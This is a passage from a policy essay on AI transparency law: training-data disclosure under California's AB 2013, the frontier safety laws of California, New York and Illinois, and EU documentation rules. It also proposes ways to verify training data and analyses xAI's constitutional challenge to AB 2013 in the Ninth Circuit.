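Illinois goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only one of the three states to require an independent annual audit, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor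 must check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough.

None of the three laws lists training data among the topics for a framework or a report on a new model. However, if a developer's framework relied on filtering virology papers out of its training data to prevent misuse, the developer would have to describe that approach, and an Illinois auditor could ask for evidence that the filter had run. A developer that relied on training its model to refuse dangerous requests could leave its training data out of the framework.

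The EU's confidential documentation covers data more directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI Act requires disclosures to governments and to companies that build on a model, as well as to the public. Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI require a provider to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers where the data came from and how the provider selected them, cleaned them and looked for unsuitable sources. The Office can therefore ask for details that a public summary leaves out, but it still receives a description of the data (level 1), not the data themselves.

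In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced, AB 1405 set up a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 let the state designate independent bodies to certify AI systems. Those proposals mainly addressed who may check a developer rather than what it must disclose about its data.

Companies also give some outside evaluators access to their models by agreement. Bommasani and colleagues want companies to disclose how long evaluators had, how deep their access went, who paid them and whether they were free to publish. An evaluator with access only to the model can test whether it will help someone make a weapon, but can't find out which training documents gave it that ability.

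| Source of oversight | Who sees the information | What they see | Does it cover training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries (AB 2013 and the EU template) | Anyone | A general description of the data | Yes, but vaguely |
| SB 53 (California) | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and risk summaries; confidential reports on internal use and incidents | Only if the developer treats it as part of managing catastrophic risk |
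| RAISE Act (New York) | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | As in California, but the office can add reporting duties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The public; the state; an independent auditor | Much the same, plus an audit with access to unredacted documents | As in California, but the auditor could check a filter the framework relies on |
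| EU technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | How the provider built and tested the model | Yes, including selection and cleaning |
| AB 1405 and SB 813, as introduced | Registered auditors and designated certifiers | Whatever an audit or certification calls for | Not specifically |
| Evaluators working with companies | The evaluators, and others if they may publish | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Only if the company agrees |

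The information about data that the public gets is too general to use. Most of the people with privileged access have no specific right to information about data, though the AI Office is the main exception.

### Have the summaries been a stepping stone?

One can reasonably argue that AB 2013 is a first step toward stronger oversight. A developer that has to publish a summary must find out what is in its data and keep records. Officials who read the summaries learn how companies build models. Legislators may also find it easier to pass a strict requirement once companies are used to a mild one. Ben Rashkovich of LASST similarly called transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling" in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

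AB 2013 is poorly designed for the first two purposes. A developer doesn't need careful records to write that it uses "publicly available data", and the law doesn't make it keep any. The law also doesn't assign any agency to read the summaries, so no officials build expertise by reading them. SB 53 does better on record-keeping, because a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, explain what kind of information it removed and why. The European duty is more promising than AB 2013 for both purposes. A provider needs some kind of inventory to give the dates and size ranges in the template, and the AI Office handles both the public summaries and the confidential documentation.

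The best evidence on whether AB 2013 made stricter laws easier to pass comes from the California report, which Newsom commissioned in September 2024. Bommasani and colleagues named five areas where the public needed to know more: data acquisition, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use models after release. They included data acquisition because the data might contain child sexual abuse material, someone might have tampered with them, one company might have bought exclusive rights to them, or their owners might not have consented. Major developers averaged only 32% for transparency about their data sources in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Bommasani and colleagues cited AB 2013 and the EU summary but still wanted "more dedicated visibility into data acquisition", so the existence of a data law hadn't persuaded them that the problem was solved.

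SB 53 followed in 2025 and was meant to implement the report's recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It covers safety practices, security and testing, but not data acquisition. AB 2013 could be the reason. The report had advised lawmakers to look for overlap with existing laws, so a second data duty might have seemed redundant. If so, AB 2013 took the place of a stronger requirement on the subject it was meant to make more transparent.

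There are other explanations, though. SB 53's drafters may simply have kept the topics closest to catastrophic risk. The law also leaves out most of the report's proposed disclosures about how people use models, which AB 2013 doesn't cover either. New York and Illinois then used almost the same list of framework topics as California.

The history of the frontier safety laws also suggests that AB 2013 had little to do with them. They go back to SB 1047, a more ambitious California bill. Legislators considered it in the same 2024 session as AB 2013, so it can't have grown out of that law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 was its replacement. The legislature credited the California report in SB 53's findings and didn't mention AB 2013.

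After SB 53 passed, it did serve as a stepping stone to laws in other states. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature repeated several of its findings almost word for word. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that the Illinois law is based on California's and New York's, and that lawmakers think the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

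The requirements also grew stricter, though not steadily. The RAISE Act originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois then passed its own audit requirement. This is fairly good evidence that one disclosure law can lead to a stronger one, but it isn't evidence about training-data summaries, because the states were building on a law about catastrophic risk.

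New York may provide the next test of the stepping-stone argument. MultiState reports that the state's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The regulator could perhaps use this power to make developers report how they filter hazardous data, without a new law. If it cited AB 2013 or the European template when doing so, that would be the first direct support for the argument.

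### Have they replaced anything?

Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute on "transparency-washing", in which a company's openness creates an illusion of real change. A developer facing calls for an audit could point to its published summary. Legislators could decide that they had dealt with AI and move on. Shen and colleagues also cite Daniel Ho's work on restaurant hygiene grades to warn that policing disclosures can take enforcers' resources away from worse conduct.

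If AB 2013 reduced the pressure on Newsom to sign a stronger safety law, the effect didn't last long. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day after AB 2013 became law, so one could argue that the milder law made it easier for him to reject the stronger one. But he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. AB 2013 also seems unlikely to have used up much political effort, since nobody in either house voted against it.

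A clearer case of substitution happened within frontier regulation, where SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill that set out to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish their plans and report on them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. SB 53 replaced stronger oversight only if SB 1047 could have become law.

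The summaries don't seem to have given the public a false sense of security either, if only because so few people appear to read them. OpenAI's five-paragraph summary would reassure few readers. The courts may pose a greater danger. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also weaken the frontier safety laws.

### What happened in other industries

Cigarette warnings are the best example of weak disclosure replacing stronger measures. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry one line saying that smoking might be hazardous to health. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a proposed skull and crossbones in South Dakota. The companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the labeling rule didn't require them to publish it. Much of it came out through lawsuits, which ended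 in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

Part of the lesson for AI is which information to demand. A training-data summary doesn't reveal what a developer knows about its model's dangers, just as a list of ingredients wouldn't have revealed what tobacco companies knew about cancer. SB 53 is better because it requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they still carry out and summarise most of those assessments themselves. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that disclosure needs independent verification.

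Nutrition labels show that a disclosure system can last a long time without verification. American regulators gave up random checks even though one check had found that nearly half the sampled products misstated their vitamin content. Part of the problem was that responsibility was divided among agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture had different procedures and definitions, and the Federal Trade Commission handled misleading advertisements.

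Competitors filled some of the gap. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink. POM was not a neutral enforcer, since the Federal Trade Commission had pursued it over its own health claims. But a juice company can buy a rival's drink and test it, whereas an AI company that buys access to a rival's model still can't inspect the data used to train it.

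Trans fats are a more encouraging case. From January 2006, the FDA required food labels to state how much trans fat a product contained, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that levels of trans fats in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labelling can't account for the whole decline, because New York City and other places restricted trans fats in restaurants during the same period. In 2015 the FDA went beyond disclosure to something close to a ban, deciding that partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source of trans fats, were no longer generally recognised as safe.

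That label had several advantages over a training-data summary. It gave one number for a substance known to be harmful. Manufacturers could use other fats, shoppers could choose other products, and any laboratory could check the claim. But a company could still write "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram. A summary of trillions of tokens has no comparable number, and nobody outside the company can test it. A developer's report that its filter missed 30% of dangerous biology documents in a test sample would be much more like the trans-fat label.

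### Which disclosures would serve safety better?

**Filter and overlap reports** are probably the easiest improvement. They would describe what a developer's filter removed and missed, and how much of each important test appeared in its training data. The cost would be fairly low for a company that already filters its data and looks for test questions, though training smaller models to measure a filter's effect would add to it. The techniques already exist, but there is no standard way to apply them, so a regulator would have to choose one.

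Lawmakers could require these reports under the frontier safety laws instead of AB 2013. Those laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Their redaction rules would also suit hazardous data. A developer could withhold a filter's search terms, tell the public it had withheld them, and in Illinois show them to the auditor. Under AB 2013, a developer protects its secrets by being vague, so readers can't tell whether it has left out something important.

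**Membership queries** would require the developer to build an index of its data in advance, so that it could answer quickly. If it stored an 8-byte fingerprint for every run of 13 tokens in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the index would take up about:

15,000,000,000,000 × 8 bytes = 120 terabytes

That is a modest amount of storage for a company that trains frontier models. Running a secure service would cost more, and so would searching for paraphrases. Exact matching is a mature technology, but Shen and colleagues say compact indexes and better definitions of a match need further research. They also note that nobody can confirm the answers without access to the data, so an auditor would have to check some of them.

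An open service could also be dangerous, because an attacker could submit virology papers one by one and work out which ones the developer had chosen to remove. It would be safer to let the public ask about their own books or personal details and reserve questions about hazardous subjects for vetted specialists.

**Tiered access** extends that idea to the data itself. The public would get a summary, vetted researchers would get some supervised access, and a regulator or auditor could see everything. Illinois already lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises, and the same precautions could apply here. The EU's Digital Services Act is another precedent, since it gives vetted researchers access to some data held by large online platforms. The main costs would be staff, secure facilities and protecting the personal information in the data. No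 law yet gives safety researchers this kind of access to the training data of frontier models.

The type of access matters a great deal. Take the earlier example of 10,000 documents about modifying dangerous viruses. In a dataset of 15 billion documents, they would be one in every 1.5 million. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them in a random sample, a researcher would need about:

3 × 1,500,000 = 4,500,000 documents

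She couldn't read that many. A random sample (level 2b) would show her what ordinary documents look like but would probably miss the dangerous ones. She would do better if she could run her own search or classifier over the whole dataset on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

**Cryptographic proofs** could stop a developer from showing an auditor one dataset after training on another. In the simplest version, the developer calculates a fingerprint of every document before training, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, which it publishes. Changing any document would change the published fingerprint. Even with 15 billion documents, the developer could later prove that a particular document was in the set by revealing only about 34 other fingerprints. This part takes little computation and uses well-established methods.

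It is much harder to prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. In one approach, proof-of-learning, the developer saves records during training so that a checker can repeat some of the steps. Shen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper whose title warns that the method is "currently more broken than you think". Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it had done the calculations correctly without revealing the data, but they still require far too much extra computation for a frontier model. A third approach is to train inside secure hardware that certifies which program ran on which data. That may be more practical, but researchers still have to make it work for modern training, and everyone would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

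A law could require developers to publish the fingerprint now and provide the full proof once it becomes affordable. If a model later turned out to be dangerous, investigators could check whether the data they received matched what the developer had committed to before training.

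## What will the court challenge mean for other AI transparency laws?

Any stronger disclosure law in the United States would have to survive a constitutional challenge, and xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 is an early test of how courts will treat such laws. California will probably win the current round, but its best argument is that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose plain facts about a product. That argument is weaker for the frontier safety laws, which also make developers publish their judgments about risk.

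### The case so far

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 began to apply. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three claims:

- California violates the First Amendment by compelling xAI to speak about its data.
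- The facts it must publish are trade secrets, so the state is taking its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it has to publish.

In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as an injunction requires. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

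Bernal wanted more evidence before deciding whether the law was valid. In his order, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its speech claim.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July, and several outside groups filed briefs on its side. One came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of AI researchers. It gave a more direct safety argument than the brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology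 (LASST). According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), the researchers argued that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination and illegal material. That is true, but a summary as general as the ones developers have published under AB 2013 can conceal them too.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in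 his court, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The appeal concerns only the injunction, so if California wins, xAI can go back to Bernal and try again with more evidence. If xAI wins, it alone may benefit at first, because it has challenged the law only as it applies to itself. The court's reasoning matters more than the result, because if it publishes an opinion that settles which First Amendment test applies, federal trial courts in all nine states will have to follow it.

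### The trade-secret and vagueness claims

These two claims are less threatening to other AI laws. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's trade secrets can count as a government taking of its property if the company reasonably expected them to stay confidential. That expectation depends on the law when the company developed the information, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. This helps xAI a little, because AB 2013 covers systems released before it passed. xAI was founded in 2023 and presumably chose some of its data before the law passed in September 2024. Its complaint is weaker for data it chose afterwards.

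California argued that a company in such a new industry should have expected more regulation. xAI replied in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in a related case, that no trade secret would be safe under that rule. xAI has a fair point, since almost any industry can expect new regulation eventually.

But xAI also has to show that AB 2013 would make it reveal a secret, and California says xAI hasn't identified one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general descriptions without apparent harm. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts those descriptions, xAI will probably have to explain why publishing a similar summary would harm it more.

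xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. This is plausible for a list of named datasets, which is what a safety researcher would want. It isn't plausible for a phrase like "publicly available data". The vagueness that makes the summaries nearly useless for safety is therefore one of California's best defences against the trade-secret claim.

LASST argues that the law is no different from an ingredient label, since xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February. The comparison doesn't favour California as clearly as LASST suggests. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision that xAI cites, another federal appeals court protected tobacco companies from having to disclose their products' secret ingredients.

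If xAI won on trade secret grounds, the frontier safety laws would probably survive, because laws like SB 53 let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The ruling would do more damage to proposals to strengthen AB 2013 by making developers name their datasets. Lawmakers could still require developers to give the names confidentially to a regulator or auditor, which would serve most safety purposes about as well.

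xAI argued that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics isn't exhaustive. Bernal thought the twelve topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, and observed that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. The law is ambiguous about whether data used in "development" means something broader than data used in "training", and he left that question for later. He also declined to consider how the law treats systems that a company licenses from others, because xAI hadn't alleged that it licensed any.

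A ruling for xAI on vagueness would mainly concern the wording of AB 2013, and California could respond by rewriting the law or abandoning it. A rewrite might help safety, because legislators would have to say exactly what a summary must contain and could ask for the size of each source or the share of documents a filter removed.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The speech claim could affect many more laws, because every transparency law makes a company say something. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three levels of scrutiny that American courts choose from when they review such laws.

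| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Who would probably win over AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Some compelled disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome | California |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | California for now, but perhaps not after a trial |
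| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |

In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such advertisements to mention that clients might still have to pay court costs. AB 2013 would easily pass the test from that case. It mostly requires developers to disclose facts, and LASST points out that they choose the words and can add any explanation they like. Writing a few paragraphs would also be little burden for a company that trains frontier models.

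Bernal seemed inclined to agree, but he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. xAI argues that it applies nowhere else, except perhaps to traditional health and safety warnings. The Ninth Circuit has already rejected such a narrow reading. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley rule that required phone shops to warn customers about radiation, although the rule wasn't correcting a misleading advertisement. The appeal judges could therefore be more lenient than Bernal.

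He used *Central Hudson* instead. Under that test, he wrote, it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from information about its data. But he also said evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use for important decisions, and that a state usually can't justify a disclosure law by "consumer curiosity" alone.

The poor quality of the summaries could hurt California in court. xAI's lawyers could present OpenAI's five-paragraph summary and ask which customer had ever chosen a product because of it. California would need better evidence of a benefit than its supporters have produced so far. More detailed summaries would help the state prove a benefit, but they would also strengthen the claim that it was exposing trade secrets.

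Under strict scrutiny, California would need a much more important purpose than helping people compare chatbots. Protecting children from sexual abuse would surely qualify, but a court would probably find AB 2013 badly tailored to that purpose because it doesn't require developers to disclose anything specifically about abuse images. The state could have written a much shorter law that required developers to disclose only whether they had checked their data for such images.

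### Facts, opinions and two conflicting precedents

To avoid strict scrutiny, California has to persuade the judges that a training-data summary is commercial speech. xAI argues that only speech proposing a sale, such as an advertisement, is commercial, and that it proposes nothing by publishing a summary it would rather withhold. Bernal followed earlier Ninth Circuit decisions under which information about an actual or potential transaction is also commercial speech. On that view, the summary qualifies because it helps people decide which model to use.

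xAI's best precedent within the Ninth Circuit is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other contested kinds of content. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. It thought that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that the law went further and made companies reveal opinions on politically charged subjects.

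xAI argues that AB 2013 does something similar. It points to the topics that ask how datasets serve a system's purpose and why a developer cleaned its data. It also says that California wants to influence what its models say by exposing "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that those words came from the California Labor Federation, and that the law itself doesn't ask about bias. California has made this slightly harder to maintain on appeal, because its brief says that the summaries help people see where a system's biases might come from. Still, a reader can use a fact to form an opinion about bias without making the developer state one.

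The leading precedent on California's side is *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to uphold an Oregon drug-pricing law. The law requires drug companies to report revenue and pricing data for certain expensive medicines, including the factors behind some price increases, and the state may publish much of that information. Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect* quotes Judge Lucy Koh's view that Oregon had a substantial interest in reducing "informational asymmetries", meaning that drug sellers know much more than buyers. A state that can require companies to explain price increases can probably also require AI companies to disclose when they collected their training data.

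xAI tries to distinguish the Oregon law because companies report to an agency there, while AB 2013 makes developers publish the information themselves. LASST replies that the agency then publishes it anyway, unless it is a confidential trade secret. If the court accepted xAI's distinction, however, laws that send information to a regulator would be safer than laws that require publication.

The company's more serious objection is that *Stolfi* is circular. The possibility that consumers might find information useful both makes it commercial speech and can justify the state in demanding it. By that reasoning, xAI argues, a state could make Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. The brief quotes Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who made a similar objection as an appeals judge in 2014. He nevertheless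 voted to uphold the law in that case, which required meat labels to name the country of origin. Judge Forrest's question suggests she shares some of this concern.

A decision from the same court nine days before the argument offers an answer. In *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate laws, again at the stage of a preliminary injunction. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* describes how it treated each kind of disclosure:

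- A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys: the court applied intermediate scrutiny, and the requirement will probably survive.
- Emissions by independent suppliers and customers: these concern other people's conduct and may rest on estimates, so the court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.
- The company's climate-related financial risks and its plans to reduce them: the court saw these as predictions and value judgments, applied strict scrutiny and blocked this requirement too.

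AB 2013 mostly resembles the first group. Buying a dataset is more like buying energy than like relying on suppliers for their emissions figures, because the developer puts the data into its own product, even if it depends on the seller to know what the data contains. The judges could therefore uphold AB 2013 and limit Forrest by holding that a state may demand facts about a company's own product but needs a much stronger justification to demand opinions, predictions or facts about others.

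### Would that reasoning protect risk assessments?

That would be good for AB 2013 but worrying for the frontier safety laws. Someone writing a risk summary under SB 53 has to predict whether a model will help people make weapons and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The court blocked the climate-risk law for requiring that kind of prediction and judgment. It had earlier blocked a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children, partly because it made businesses "opine on" those risks.

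The consumer argument is also weaker for risk assessments. A customer choosing between two chatbots may want to know whether one was trained on medical journals. She has less reason as a customer to care whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since she would face that danger whichever one she bought. Information about that danger is useful mainly to governments, researchers and the public. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a broader argument, in which transparency helps people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens". That argument fits risk assessments better, but it moves the state's case further from the ordinary idea of commercial speech.

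Frontier safety laws have a major advantage over AB 2013. Preventing an attack that kills dozens of people is plainly a compelling interest, so a state could meet that part of even the strictest test. It would have more trouble showing that it needs developers to publish their assessments. In the climate case, the court suggested encouraging voluntary disclosures instead, and found too little evidence that mandatory risk reports would reduce emissions. An AI company could point out that several developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A state could answer that companies can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, but it would also want evidence that publication makes developers behave more safely.

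Scientific disagreement could also make AI transparency laws harder to defend. Courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because experts disputed the danger. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. But those warnings required companies to repeat the state's conclusion, whereas SB 53 lets a developer conclude that its model is safe. That difference should help SB 53 in court, although it didn't save the climate-risk law.

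Some parts of the frontier laws look much safer than others. A report that an incident occurred is a statement of fact, as is a model's test score. A developer's framework is a less clear case. *X Corp.* suggests that a state may be able to make a company publish its existing policies, but SB 53 also lists the subjects a framework must address. Illinois's audits mostly require access to documents rather than public statements, so a ruling about compelled publication may not affect them much.

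Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts connected to the product instead of judgments. The filter and overlap reports described earlier would fit this advice well because they contain figures about the developer's own product. The law should define which documents count as hazardous and how to measure overlap, because otherwise the developer has to make a contestable judgment before it can report a number.

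But a safety law can't avoid asking for developers' judgment altogether. Two developers could report identical test scores and disagree about whether a model with those scores was safe to release, and their reasons might be what outsiders most need to know. If the courts make it hard to require developers to publish those reasons, states may have to rely more on confidential reports, and the public would have to trust officials to read them carefully.

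### How far each ruling would reach

A ruling upholding the law under *Zauderer* would help other AI transparency laws most. It would give states a secure legal basis for requiring factual disclosures about AI products and would discourage companies from suing over them. It still might not cover laws that require developers to disclose their opinions about risk.

If the Ninth Circuit used intermediate scrutiny, as Bernal did, AB 2013 would survive for now, but each new law would need its own evidence. Companies would have more reason to sue, and even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a state. LASST's Ben Rashkovich told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models became more capable. This concern seems realistic because xAI has already brought a second case, suing Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI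 Act (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

A ruling that even AB 2013 must pass strict scrutiny would be the worst outcome. If a date range and a list of data types aren't commercial speech, a published risk assessment almost certainly isn't either. SB 53 would then be in serious danger of being struck down, although that would take a separate case.

A Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, so Transformer's headline claim that the lawsuit could "kill all AI transparency laws" overstates what such a ruling could do. The appeals court that covers New York has its own precedents, including a 2001 decision that upheld a labeling requirement for products containing mercury. Judges elsewhere might find the Ninth Circuit's reasoning persuasive, or they could reject it.

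The Supreme Court could do more damage, possibly in a case that has nothing to do with AI. The drug industry has asked it to overturn *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, the industry's petition asks the Court to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for laws that correct "information asymmetries" about products, and whether companies in heavily regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that they do this for only about a dozen petitions a year. Morgan, who works for a group that opposes the Oregon law, takes the request as a hopeful sign. It does show interest, but the Court hasn't agreed to hear the case.

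xAI filed its brief in that case because Bernal had relied on *Stolfi*. If the Court overturned that decision, California would lose its most useful precedent. LASST says that older Ninth Circuit cases, such as the one about phone radiation, would still support AB 2013. They would if the Court ruled narrowly. If it held that only speech proposing a sale is commercial, those cases would be in trouble as well, and so would disclosure laws in every state.

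### Did AB 2013 put stronger laws at risk?

AB 2013 is arguably responsible for some of this danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend. AB 2013 is an obviously weak test case because it includes little explanation of who will use the summaries, has no exception for trade secrets, and applies to systems released before it passed. If xAI wins, California may have endangered valuable safety laws by requiring documents that hardly anybody reads.

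The reply is that companies would have brought these questions to court anyway. The disputes over drug prices, climate reports and social media all raised them independently of AB 2013, and the Supreme Court may settle the main question in the Oregon case. A developer that objected to SB 53 could also have challenged it directly.

I mostly accept this reply about which test applies, since the other cases would have forced the courts to decide that eventually. AB 2013 may even be a better first case than SB 53 because it mainly requires the disclosure of facts. A court that began with SB 53 would have had to consider predictions about catastrophe and might have written a broader opinion against compelled disclosure.

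The criticism is stronger when applied to how the law was written. California could have made AB 2013 easier to defend by adding a redaction rule like SB 53's and giving better reasons for each topic. But a loss caused by those faults would do limited harm to other transparency laws. For instance, if a court found AB 2013's summaries too vague to help consumers, a state could still defend a law requiring precise, useful information.

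### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Even if the state laws survive in court, the federal government could pre-empt (override) them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His executive order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would pre-empt conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and AB 2013 was still in force almost a year later.

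Congress has clearer power to do this. By June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for the most influential models, covering where their training data come from, how developers train them and whether they collect data from users. Depending on its wording, such a law could replace AB 2013 or operate alongside it.

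A national law would be better for safety than the state laws if it required more useful information and had an agency check it. It would be worse if it overrode the state laws and required summaries as general as California's. A national law also wouldn't avoid the constitutional problem, because the First Amendment applies to Congress as well as to the states.
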